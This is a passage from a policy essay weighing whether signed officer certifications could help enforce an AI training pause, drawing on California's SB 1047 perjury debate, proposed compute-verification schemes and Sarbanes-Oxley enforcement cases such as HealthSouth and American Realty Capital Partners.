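Under a law that punishes negligence, the chance of conviction might be 40%, and the expected harm rises to 0.6, forty times as much. But an investigation is unpleasant even when it ends without a conviction. If half of the discovered errors lead to an investigation, and each one does the signer 5 units of harm, that adds 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.5 × 5 = 0.0375 under either law. So where the law punishes only knowing falsehood, an honest officer has more to fear from investigation than from conviction, and a promise that honest people will not go to prison addresses less than half of the expected harm.

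The most serious version of the problem is that careful people might turn down jobs that require signing a certificate. The jobs would then go to people less troubled by signing, making the certificate less reliable. This is speculative. These jobs are among the best paid and most sought after in the industry, so a developer would probably find a careful person willing to take one.

### California's perjury clause

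Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety protocols, test for dangerous capabilities, and be able to shut their models down, but it did not impose a pause. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and an amendment narrowed this to those whose training computing power cost more than $100 million.

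An early version of the California bill would have required some developers to certify a prediction under penalty of perjury. If a developer determined, before training a model, that it could rule out a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties, it would escape many of the bill's duties but would have to certify that determination, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 text. Developers that could not make the determination would certify their compliance every year, with the signature of the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The committee did not mention perjury when it described this annual certificate.

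The June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) extended the penalty of perjury to the annual certification of "compliance with the requirements of this section". The signer also had to describe the hazardous capabilities that the model had or might reasonably have, and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would be insufficient.

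One requirement the officer would have sworn to was a limit on training. A developer would have had to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk remained that a person, or the model itself, could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. A senior officer would therefore have sworn each year that the company had not started a training run that this limit prohibited. That statement would have been close to a certificate for a training pause, though it would have rested on a judgement about risk.

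Under the June text, a developer that wrongly but in good faith claimed the exemption would count as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. On June 18, after the Senate had passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, an Assembly committee took up amendments that removed the exemption but kept the annual certificate (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024).

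Y Combinator, an investment firm that funds and trains young companies, then wrote a letter that roughly 140 AI start-ups also signed. They warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill*. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made the same point in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. In its example, an attacker asks a model to write a professional-sounding email from a plant's IT director and uses it to steal passwords. The group suggested that the model's developer might then face a perjury investigation, and compared this to prosecuting Ford because bank robbers drove a Mustang. In July, a policy official at Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told Fortune (2024) that the scale of the opposition had come as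 a surprise.

On July 1, Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that the claim about jail was "categorically false", because perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath. People already sign under penalty of perjury when they fill in a tax return or apply for a driver's license. Wiener added that good-faith mistakes and wrong predictions about how a model will perform are not perjury.

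The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied a month later with a more careful argument. It conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but objected to what officers would have to swear to. It argued that nobody can state precisely how large a harm a model might reasonably cause, or how likely a safety protocol is to fail. An officer would have to choose which risks to include and how to describe them, and might face prosecution for leaving out a dire but improbable outcome.

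The firm predicted that start-ups would hire lawyers, that the lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk, and that the certificates would become long and uninformative. It cited an accounting study in which financial analysts made worse decisions as disclosure increased past a certain point. The cost would fall hardest on small companies, since big ones already employ plenty of lawyers. The firm also predicted a chilling effect on developers, but its discussion of perjury gives no example of anyone who had abandoned a project or turned down a job over such a certificate.

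### Which side read the clause correctly

Wiener, not Y Combinator, read the clause correctly. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explained that a person commits perjury in California by willfully stating that something is true while knowing that it is false. A developer that fails to foresee a misuse has not said anything it knew to be false. The phishing story doesn't describe perjury either, because nobody at the developer lies in it.

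Wiener's description of perjury as "an intentional lie" was a little too reassuring, though, because Section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. A chief technology officer who swore without qualification that the company had complied, but had checked nothing, might therefore have committed perjury without knowing of any violation. An officer who had checked and sincerely believed the statement would still have had a defense. Neither Wiener's letter nor Andreessen Horowitz's discussion of perjury mentions Section 125. The section is arguably an attraction for supporters of certification, since it covers some officers who would prefer not to check for violations.

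The statements were vague, as Andreessen Horowitz said, but this put honest signers in less danger than the firm claimed. An officer who gives an honest opinion about a model's risks does not commit perjury if the opinion turns out to be mistaken. Prosecutors would need something like an internal memo in which the officer took seriously a risk that the certificate then denied. The vague wording would also have made it hard to convict anyone, because even a dishonest officer could always claim to have meant something defensible.

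Brookings also offered the reassurance that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and even more rarely win, because intent is hard to prove. The phrase "penalty of perjury" serves more to impress on people that they should tell the truth. But rare prosecution reassures dishonest officers too, which partly undermines the clause's purpose. The better defense is that the law punishes only those who knowingly certify something false, which protects honest officers without protecting liars. Brookings recorded some critics' fear that an ambitious prosecutor would use the clause against a company. That fear is reasonable if investigations hurt people who did nothing wrong.

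A pause that limits computation would avoid most of this trouble, because its certificate would not contain a list of possible catastrophes that lawyers could lengthen. Andreessen Horowitz's argument applies fully to a pause that depends on how dangerous a model might be.

The argument about start-ups is also weaker. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that even early-stage AI companies routinely spend more than $100 million on training. That may be true of the companies venture capitalists favor most, but a company that can spend that much on computing can also afford legal advice.

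### What the August amendments changed

Wiener gave up the perjury clause anyway, in the amendments of August 15. They also changed "certifications of compliance" to "statements of compliance", which companies would send to the state attorney general. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which also sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the bill now created no new criminal liability and that existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency would cover the statements. At least one opponent gave some credit for the change. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* called the bill "genuinely improved" but complained that its fines could still bankrupt an individual or a small company.

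The sponsors in effect accepted the redundancy argument. They kept the compulsory signature but left it to existing laws to punish liars. Brookings thought the change might not matter much because perjury convictions are so rare.

The text that the California Legislature passed at the end of August still required "a statement of compliance" signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. It also required the signer to describe how they had verified compliance, including what materials they had reviewed, what testing supported the statement, and how to contact any outsiders they had relied on. The June version of the annual certificate did not require this description, which may well be worth more than the threat of perjury. An officer who has to list the records they reviewed can't easily sign without reviewing any, and an investigator would know where to start.

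Other changes in August weakened the statement. The attorney general could have sought the bill's main civil penalty only for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a first violation, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, which is $10 million for a model that cost $100 million. The developer would have paid it, and there was no penalty specifically for the officer who signed. A false statement that had not yet caused such harm or posed such a threat would not have carried this penalty, although the attorney general could still have asked a court for an injunction or other relief.

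A rule like that would be almost useless for a training pause, because a model trained in secret might harm nobody for a year. The final bill also dropped the duty not to start a risky training run. It banned using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and required an annual statement only while the model or a derivative remained in commercial or public use.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. By then the perjury clause was gone, and his main objection in the veto message was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people use them. The bill's successor, SB 53, left out the officer's signature.

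The clause did not last long enough to show whether it would have scared off careful people. During a training pause, some of that fear would be useful. A head of research who stops at half the permitted computation for fear of miscounting gives up some lawful work but keeps the company well clear of a breach. The loss matters more if fear also stops work the pause was meant to allow, such as safety research, which often involves training models, or repairs to products already in use. Whether an anxious officer would cancel such work depends largely on how close it comes to the limit. A team fine-tuning a small model at a thousandth of the limit has little reason to stop, but one making a safety fix to a model already near the limit might have to wait for legal advice.

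## The view that a signature helps only beside independent evidence

The arguments so far have mostly treated the chance of detection as fixed. Researchers who study verification, or how one party can check that another is keeping an agreement, look for ways to raise it. They usually have in mind rival governments checking each other's AI projects, so they expect cheats to have billions of dollars and a state's help. A certificate is weak evidence under those conditions because the suspect writes it. At least one of these researchers would collect certificates anyway, as an easy addition to evidence from chips, inspectors and staff.

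### Checking a developer that may be lying

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) look for checks that make it hard for a developer to get away with lying. They rate developers' self-reported test results as easy to arrange but say these provide "very little confidence" on their own. A certificate without independent evidence is the same kind of self-report.

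On this view, self-reports are still useful as the starting point for a check called compute accounting. A data centre's operator keeps a register of the jobs its chips have run. Inspectors rerun parts of those jobs in another data centre that both sides trust and compare the results with the register. They then subtract the time used by the confirmed jobs from the total time the chips had available. If too little time remains for a prohibited run, the developer has shown that those chips stayed within the limit.

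A hypothetical developer with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in a 90-day quarter. A training run of 10^26 operations needs about 69 million. If inspectors confirm jobs that used 200 million, the remaining 16 million is less than a quarter of what the run needs. The developer could still spread the run over five quarters, so inspectors would have to keep a running total of unconfirmed chip-hours.

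The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would use a similar check. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, inspectors could rerun the declared jobs, and operators would have to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not adequately verify.

Compute accounting cannot find chips that nobody has declared. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore look for false declarations and hidden data centres separately. They describe six layers of verification, each intended to be able to verify compliance on its own once fully built.

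| Layer | How it could reveal a prohibited run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | The chips log traces of their own activity | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Measurements show more computing than the declared jobs explain | Unsolved technical problems and wide margins of error |
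| Whistleblower programs | An employee reports the run | Depends on how many people take part and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Answers conflict or sound false | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages or hacking expose the run | Hard for other countries to confirm |

The first three layers need much more research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one way to gather raw evidence of what a group of chips has done, but leaves open how inspectors would decide whether the work was allowed. The last three layers need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart estimate that whistleblower programs and interviews could be ready in less than a year, so a pause that began soon would rely heavily on what people say.

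### What staff know, and how a developer could keep them quiet

Large training projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out others who might notice a violation, such as data-centre maintenance workers and suppliers' staff. Getting hundreds of people to keep a secret is hard, particularly if some think the project is dangerous.

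Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send relevant employees to a nearby office that the inspectors control. Every visit could be the same length, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Employees could also read the parts of the company's declarations that concern their own work, on a screen that neither the company's representative nor the inspector can see. Reading the declarations helps even when the employee knows of no violation. An engineer whose project used 2,000 chips might find that the company had declared 20,000 for it, which would leave the other 18,000 free for something else.

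Staff can also protect the technical layers, because a developer that wants to fool a power meter or tamper with a chip needs people to do it, and any of them might talk. This is probably the best reason to combine the layers, since defeating one may create witnesses for another.

A determined developer could give the secret run to a small, carefully chosen team and tell everyone else as little as possible. Baker and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether rewards and protection for whistleblowers would overcome this secrecy. Automation makes the run easier to hide, because AI systems that write the code and run the experiments leave fewer human witnesses. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of requiring developers to train these systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The developer could remove that training, but whoever removed it would then know about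 the run.

A certificate is more vulnerable to employer pressure than a confidential interview. An employee can reveal a prohibited training run in an interview while still appearing loyal, but the employer immediately knows if an officer refuses to sign. The company also chooses who holds the certifying job. A certificate is therefore a poor substitute for an interview, though it could give the interviewer a specific statement to ask about.

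### The one proposal that includes signatures

Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and the draft treaty all rely on interviews and whistleblowers for evidence from staff, but none of them includes signed staff statements. The treaty comes fairly close, because it protects people who report "falsification of declarations", cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them, and offers them and their families asylum. But the data centre's operator makes the declarations, and no named employee has to swear to them.

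Aaron Scher, a co-author of the treaty, does propose signatures in a later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which lists 28 ways to check a ban on certain AI research. One would require high-risk organisations to periodically submit statements from several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, that no restricted research is active or planned. Scher cites Sections 302 and 906 of Sarbanes-Oxley as the model. Asking several employees to sign gives the regulator more chances of a refusal, provided that they decide independently.

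Scher calls these statements cheap and straightforward to introduce, but "ineffective against a highly competent adversary". They come sixth in an informal ranking of twelve measures for known organisations, behind measures such as AI review of the company's code and full-time on-site auditors. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best for finding secret projects.

The low ranking makes sense given the violators Scher has in mind. A secret government project would file no certificates, or would file false ones without much worry. A rogue academic may have no colleagues to sign. Signatures suit the remaining kind of violator, an established developer such as OpenAI or DeepSeek that generally obeys the law, because an employee there might take the statement seriously enough to ask questions or refuse to sign.

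Personal certifications might be more useful for a ban on research than for a limit on training runs, because research leaves less physical evidence. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small, so inspectors would depend more on what researchers told them, but they would also have less evidence for catching a lie.

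### What supports an officer's signature under Sarbanes-Oxley

Congress also required other checks alongside officers' certificates. Section 404(a) of the Act requires management to assess the company's financial controls every year and publish its conclusion. *Internal Controls* (2013), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, explains that Section 404(b) also requires an independent auditor to examine the controls and report on them. To test a rule that a second manager must approve large payments, an auditor might check a sample of those payments for the second approval. During a training pause, the auditor could compare a data centre's power use with its log of computing jobs to see whether any large job was missing from the log.

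The audit requirement applies to companies with at least $75 million in publicly held shares (Belina 2018, *Occurrence and Consequences of Surprise Internal Control Disclosures*). In 2020, the SEC exempted many of those with annual revenue below $100 million. GAO had suggested that the SEC consider making companies disclose whether they had obtained the audit, and since 2020 companies have done so by marking a box on the cover of the annual report. A pause certificate could carry a similar notice, so readers would know whether anyone had checked it.

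Even at large companies, officers sign for more than the auditor examines. They certify every quarter, but the auditor reports on controls once a year. Audit Analytics' *Ineffective Disclosure Controls, 2005-2015* adds that Section 302 covers the controls behind all of a company's required disclosures, such as a change of director, while Section 404 covers only controls over financial reporting.

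These gaps offer some evidence of how well a signature works with less support. Officers began certifying in August 2002, more than two years before the first control audits. Stephens (2011), in *External auditor characteristics and internal control reporting under SOX section 302*, found that companies were then more likely to disclose weak controls if they had an industry-leading auditor, and less likely if they had kept the same auditor for longer. All the officers were subject to the same certification rule, so the difference suggests that their candour depended partly on who else was checking, though it could also reflect other differences between the companies. Belina studied a related problem, in which a company's annual report discloses a material weakness that its quarterly reports did not.

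Other evidence suggests that management's word can help without an audit. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* looked at companies worth less than $150 million. Once companies exempt from control audits had to publish management's own assessment, their likelihood of a material misstatement fell more than it did at audited companies. But the audited companies had started reporting about three years earlier and may already have fixed their easiest problems. Ge and McVay (2005), in *The Disclosure of Material Weaknesses in Internal Control after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, also suggest that people who face greater legal liability may search harder for weaknesses. If so, requiring a signature can lead signers to gather some of the evidence that supports it.

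In written testimony to a House committee, Cunningham (2025) argued that officers' certifications and board oversight should carry more regulatory weight than "audit boilerplate", because control audits cost companies a lot. Control audits do often give no warning of fraud. In a study by Dain Donelson, Matthew Ege and John McInnis, reported by CPA Practice Advisor, auditors had reported a material weakness before the fraud came to light in only 36 of 127 cases. Still, companies with a reported weakness were 80% to 90% more likely than others to disclose a fraud later, so the reports gave investors a real but unreliable warning.

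None of this evidence tests a signature without any independent check. Even a public company that is exempt from the control audit must have an outside auditor check its annual accounts, and its officers know that. An AI developer has no comparable annual audit of its training runs, and the auditors promised under the White House Accord may not provide one.

The likely result, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments check claims about AI safety, is that a company can satisfy a law by vouching for itself while outsiders remain unable to check what it said. The paper proposes comparing how much access to an AI system a rule's evidence assumes with how much independent checkers actually have. A certificate about a computation limit would do badly in that comparison unless the pause also let someone outside the company see its job logs and power data.

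Without such access, a regulator can learn little from a certificate beyond whether the officer was willing to sign it.

### How far one signature should move an observer

Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator is 90% confident a developer is keeping the pause, and then receives a signed certificate. How much the certificate should raise that confidence depends on how often officers would sign if the company were complying and how often they would sign if it were not. An honest officer whose company is keeping the pause signs 98% of the time and otherwise refuses out of caution or doubt about the records. A dishonest officer who knows the company is breaking the pause signs 90% of the time.

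By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the regulator's confidence after a signature is

(0.90 × 0.98) / (0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.90) = 0.882 / 0.972 ≈ 91%.

After a refusal, it is

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.018 / 0.028 ≈ 64%.

The signature raises the probability that the company is complying by less than one percentage point, because nearly all officers sign whether or not their company is complying. A refusal lowers it by about 26 points, because officers at violating companies are five times as likely to refuse as officers at compliant ones. But among 1,000 developers like this one, only 28 officers would refuse, and the 972 who signed would include those at 90 of the 100 violators. Of the 28 who refused, 18 would work for companies that had done nothing wrong, so a refusal is a good reason to inspect a company but not to penalize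 it.

These figures leave out officers whom colleagues have deceived. Such officers would sign as readily as honest officers at compliant companies, so the regulator would learn even less from a signature. A second certificate from the same officer three months later would also add little, since someone who lied once will probably lie again.

The result changes a good deal with the signing rates:

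| Honest officers who sign | Dishonest officers who sign | Confidence after a signature | Confidence after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 90% | 91% | 64% |
| 80% | 90% | 89% | 95% |
| 98% | 50% | 95% | 26% |

In the second row, the law has frightened so many honest officers that they refuse to sign more often than liars do. A signature is then slight evidence of a violation, and a refusal is evidence of compliance.

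In the third row, inspections or chip records make lying risky enough that half of the dishonest officers refuse to sign. A signature now raises confidence to 95%, and a refusal is strong evidence of a violation.

A regulator would usually learn more from an inspection than from the certificate. If an inspection detects 80% of violations and raises a false alarm at 5% of compliant companies, a clean result alone would raise the regulator's confidence from 90% to about 98%. A signature at the rates in the first row would add only about a fifth of a percentage point.

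## How often false certifications have been punished

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC has seldom brought a civil case over a false certification, and almost never over the certification alone. Criminal prosecutors have won convictions under Section 906, but they lost the trial that lawyers watched most closely.

### The SEC's civil cases

*Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) is the first study of how the SEC enforces the certification requirement. From 2020 to 2024, the SEC accused a chief executive or chief financial officer of violating Rule 13a-14, the rule that puts Section 302 into effect, in fewer than two dozen cases, according to Steinberg and Steinberg's summary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 and 583 in fiscal 2024.

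That comparison makes the record look worse than it is, because the totals include cases against investment advisers, brokers and others who never sign these certificates. The NYU Pollack Center for Law & Business and Cornerstone Research counted 80 actions against public companies and their subsidiaries in fiscal 2024. At that rate there would be 400 over five years, and the certification cases would equal at most about 6% of that number. This is still low, because when a public company misstates its accounts, two of its officers have normally certified them.

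The SEC appears to have brought only one case in which the sole charge against an officer was knowingly signing a false certificate. It has brought no standalone case against an officer who was merely negligent. In the other cases, the SEC added the certification charge to a claim of fraud or of helping with fraud.

These two findings deserve different weight. An officer who knowingly certifies false accounts has nearly always committed securities fraud as well, so the SEC has little reason to charge the false certification alone. A careless officer has not committed fraud, so the false certification might be the best charge available. Steinberg and Steinberg read Rule 13a-14 as covering negligence. If they are right, the SEC has passed up its easiest cases for more than twenty years.

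The SEC has settled many certification claims on the basis that the officer was negligent, but if the officer fights the case in court, the SEC brings a fraud claim. Settling on the lesser charge of false certification therefore benefits both sides, because the officer avoids a fraud finding and the SEC avoids a trial.

The SEC's reluctance to pursue false certificates on their own looks more like a preference than a fear of losing. Robert Zito, a New York lawyer, reviewed five years of SEC cases and found the agency disinclined to pursue a certificate without underlying fraud or a significant accounting irregularity. Uncertain law may also have made it cautious. Zito wrote in *SOX 302 Certifications* that Section 302 implies strict liability, under which an officer could be liable without fault, while Steinberg and Steinberg say it requires at least negligence. The trial judge in *SEC v.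 Jensen* allowed claims only against officers who filed no certificate, but the Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in 2016.

Steinberg and Steinberg call it a deliberate policy choice. Most of the officers the SEC pursued worked for very small public companies. Enforcement against officers of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, is "nearly nonexistent". In a companion article, *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Enforcement Based on Deficient Disclosure* (2025), Marc Steinberg rates the SEC's enforcement as relatively robust overall but criticises the agency for declining to bring cases against directors and officers of large companies.

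Some of this has a more innocent explanation. The chief executive of a company with thirty employees probably saw the misleading document and may have written it. At a company with a hundred thousand, an investigator has to work up through many layers of staff, and the officers can produce sub-certifications from their subordinates. The leading AI developers are closer to the larger company, though the group that runs their largest training jobs is much smaller than the workforce.

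The penalties at small companies can also be modest. Posner, a securities lawyer, described a settlement in which the former chief executive and chief financial officer of Kiromic, a small biotechnology company, paid $125,000 and $20,000 respectively over disclosure failures. The company, which had reported itself, paid nothing.

Enforcement fell sharply in 2025. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity* counted only 10 new accounting and auditing cases that year, 68% fewer than in 2024 and about a fifth of the average for the previous eight years. Certification charges usually accompany such cases, so they have probably become rarer too. Settlements fell from $907 million to $31 million, and 98% of the 2025 total came in the three weeks before Gary Gensler resigned as SEC chair on January 20.

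The SEC began four accounting cases in the last eight months of 2025, after Paul Atkins became chair in April. It had begun 17 in the same part of Jay Clayton's first year as chair, and 30 in Gensler's. Margaret Ryan, the director of enforcement, said in February 2026 that she cared more about the quality and impact of investigations than about "chasing numbers".

### HealthSouth and the finance chief who tried not to sign

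Weston Smith became chief financial officer of HealthSouth in August 2001, about five years into the hospital chain's fraud. His colleague William Owens testified that, less than a week after Sarbanes-Oxley became law, Smith told him he "just couldn't sign the certifications and was quitting" (Washington Post, *Law on CEO Awareness on Trial With HealthSouth's Scrushy*, 2005).

Smith later told a meeting of finance executives that he had read about the possible 20-year prison sentence, according to the trade magazine CFO. His colleagues could not easily let him resign, because losing the finance chief just before the first certificate was due would have alerted the authorities. Smith said that Richard Scrushy, the chief executive, compared running a big company to running the Mafia, saying "You don't just walk away," and asked what would become of the executives' families if the fraud came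 out.

*United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, the Department of Justice's original indictment, alleges that Scrushy also offered Smith, who was reluctant to sign, the top finance job at a part of the company that HealthSouth was going to spin off. The conspirators believed this part was "clean". Smith signed, and on August 14, 2002, the company filed the certificate with a report that overstated HealthSouth's assets by about $1.5 billion.

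Smith then moved to a different post, and other people signed the next certificate in November. By then Owens had become chief executive and Malcolm McVay chief financial officer. A pause that required signatures only from the current holders of certain jobs would have the same weakness, because a developer could quietly replace a head of research who was uneasy about signing and still give the regulator a complete set of signatures. Requiring a final statement from anyone who leaves a certifying job would help.

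The objections from Smith and the accounting staff interrupted the fraud. In their charges, prosecutors treated the third quarter of 2002 as the one recent period in which HealthSouth did not inflate its income. The company still had more than $1 billion of invented assets on its books, and its officers certified them.

In August 2002, HealthSouth explained a coming drop in its reported profits by announcing that a change in Medicare billing rules would cost it $175 million a year. The real effect was $20 million to $30 million, according to CFO's account. A newspaper article about the announcement prompted the SEC to open an investigation that autumn. Fear of signing may therefore have done more to expose the fraud by prompting this lie than by leading Smith to talk to the government.

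Smith went to the government only after seven months. The Los Angeles Times' *Exec Calls HealthSouth Hot Line a Joke* reports his testimony that he called a lawyer on February 27, 2003, and met federal authorities on March 11, becoming the first HealthSouth executive to report the fraud. The FBI searched the company's headquarters within about a week of that meeting.

It is harder to tell whether the certificate sent him there. The Observer's *Former HealthSouth whistleblower addresses ethics* (2014), a report of a talk by Smith, says he named Sarbanes-Oxley as a primary reason for leaving and refusing to continue the fraud. But by March 2003 the SEC was also investigating, major investors wanted Scrushy out, and a plan to take the company private was failing because it relied on cash that HealthSouth did not have. Some people also speculated that Smith wanted to protect his wife, who had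 worked in finance at the company. The law clearly frightened Smith in August 2002 and probably contributed to his confession, but it was not enough to make him confess while the fraud was still working.

Signing a false certificate may even have delayed Smith's confession, because he could no longer report the fraud without admitting to a new crime. Prosecutors alleged that Scrushy controlled his officers partly by reminding them that they had already broken the law.

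All five men who had served as HealthSouth's finance chief pleaded guilty. Aaron Beam and Michael Martin had left the position before 2002, so only Smith, Owens and McVay faced a certification charge. In *Former HealthSouth Chief Financial Officer Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2003), the Department of Justice said it believed Smith's was the first such charge in the country.

A judge sentenced Smith to 27 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.5 million. It was the longest sentence in the case up to then, according to the Associated Press' *HealthSouth whistle-blower gets jail and $1.5 million fine* (2005). Owens later received five years. Beam, who had helped start the fraud and retired in 1997 without telling anyone about it, served three months.

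Given those sentences, an engineer who has signed one false statement about a training run would see little reason to come forward. A pause law could change this by promising leniency to a signer who corrects a false certificate before investigators find the run. The leniency would have to be generous for the first person to come forward and much smaller for the rest, or everyone involved might wait.

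### The trial of Richard Scrushy

A grand jury indicted Scrushy on 85 counts in October 2003. Before the trial, his lawyers asked the court to throw out the certification charges, arguing that Section 906 was unconstitutionally vague. They said that an ordinary person could not tell what "fairly presents, in all material respects" meant, and that "willfully certifies" does not describe a crime, since certifying something is innocent in itself.

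Judge Karon Bowdre of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama rejected both arguments in *United States v. Scrushy* in November 2004. She reasoned that accountants and courts had used terms like "material" and "fairly presents" for decades, and that Congress had adopted their established meanings. As for the second argument, many criminal statutes use "willfully" with a verb that describes an otherwise innocent act, including a tax law that punishes people who willfully sign a return they do not believe to be true.

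"Prohibited training" has no such history, so the drafters of a pause would have to define it. A limit on computation would survive a challenge like Scrushy's more easily than a ban on dangerous work.

The ruling let the charges proceed and set out what the government had to prove. For the more serious version of the offence, which carries a 20-year maximum sentence, prosecutors had to show that Scrushy knew the report was materially false and certified it anyway, that he knew the law forbade this, and that he specifically intended to break it. Bowdre took this description from the prosecutors' brief and called the level of proof "stringent".

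The evidence against Scrushy looked strong when his trial opened in January 2005. All five former finance chiefs testified that he was involved, and Owens had secretly recorded conversations with him for the FBI. The defence conceded the fraud but claimed that Scrushy hadn't known about it, the excuse Congress had wanted to take away. It argued that "rats in the accounting department" had carried out the fraud and hidden it from their boss, as a reporter who covered the trial told PBS NewsHour in *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*.

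The jury began deliberating on May 19 and at one point told Judge Bowdre that it could not agree on any of the 36 remaining counts. Bowdre told the jurors to keep trying and later replaced one who had fallen ill. On June 28, the jury acquitted Scrushy on all 36 counts.

Eight jurors explained the verdict to reporters, saying they had not found the main witnesses credible and thought the prosecution had offered no substantial evidence linking Scrushy to the fraud (Reeves, 2005, *Scrushy acquitted on all counts in HealthSouth fraud*). One had hoped for "something more than hearsay". Another said that the fraud was there but "the smoking gun wasn't" (Fox News, *HealthSouth Founder Scrushy Acquitted on All Counts*).

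Some lawyers blamed the trial's location in Birmingham, Alabama, where Scrushy was a well-known philanthropist. Before the trial, he had joined a local church and appeared on Christian television. John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia, told the Los Angeles Times in *Hometown Victory for Scrushy* (2005) that a jury in a neutral city with some business experience would have convicted him quickly. That may be right, but the jurors' complaint about the witnesses was reasonable. All five finance chiefs had admitted to lying about the accounts and hoped for lighter sentences in return for their testimony. Prosecutors had produced no document that showed Scrushy directing the fraud.

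Scrushy's signature was not in doubt, but it proved only that he had vouched for the accounts. The jury had to decide whether he knew they were false. Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom also told a jury that he had known nothing, and that jury convicted him a few months before Scrushy's acquittal, although WorldCom's fraud came to light before Section 906 existed. Scrushy later went to prison for bribing a former governor of Alabama.

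A trial over a secret training run could easily go the same way. The likely witnesses would be engineers who had taken part in the run and wanted leniency, and the chief executive would blame them. The executive's written approval of the chip allocation would be stronger evidence for the prosecution than testimony from five of those engineers.

### The conviction of Brian Block

Prosecutors did better against Brian Block, the chief financial officer of American Realty Capital Partners, which owned commercial property. In 2014, an employee warned Block that the company had overstated a measure of cash flow per share that investors watched closely. It had reported 26 cents for the first quarter, when the correct number was 23.

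Correcting the method in the second quarter would have revealed the earlier error. On July 28, Block met two colleagues in his office, and they put made-up numbers into the spreadsheet he was using for the calculation. The company filed the report the next day with Block's certificates under Sections 302 and 906. This account comes from *Former Chief Financial Officer Of American Realty Capital Partners (“ARCP”) Found Guilty*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York.

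In June 2017, a Manhattan jury convicted Block of one count of conspiracy, one of securities fraud, two of making false filings and two of submitting false certifications. The judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the press release *Former Chief Financial Officer Of American Realty Capital Partners Sentenced*.

Prosecutors had evidence against Block that they had lacked against Scrushy. The false numbers were in a spreadsheet that Block himself was using, they matched nothing in the company's ledger, and somebody had warned him about the error beforehand. A prosecutor with evidence like that can prove false certification, but can also prove fraud without relying on the certificate.

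Block's sentence shows that the punishment for a false certification can be far lighter than the 20-year maximum that legislators like to quote. An executive who knows about his case will be far less frightened than one who expects 20 years.

### Why prosecutors seldom rely on the certificate

In each of these criminal cases, prosecutors combined the certification charge with others.

| Officer | Charges besides false certification | Result |
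|---|---|---|
| Weston Smith, HealthSouth | Conspiracy, securities fraud | Pleaded guilty, 27 months |
| William Owens, HealthSouth | Conspiracy, wire fraud | Pleaded guilty, five years |
| Malcolm McVay, HealthSouth | Conspiracy | Pleaded guilty |
| Richard Scrushy, HealthSouth | Conspiracy, fraud, false statements, money laundering | Acquitted on all counts |
| Brian Block, American Realty Capital Partners | Conspiracy, securities fraud, false filings | Convicted on all six counts, 18 months |

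The main reason is that false certification and fraud charges need nearly the same evidence. To convict an officer of false certification, prosecutors must prove that the accounts were materially false and that the officer knew it, which is most of a fraud case. In The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected*, Timothy Hoeffner, a lawyer who represents companies and their officers, called the certification charge "just another variation" on the accusation of fraud.

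If prosecutors cannot prove knowledge, both charges fail, because Section 906 has no lower standard they can fall back on. This happened in Birmingham.

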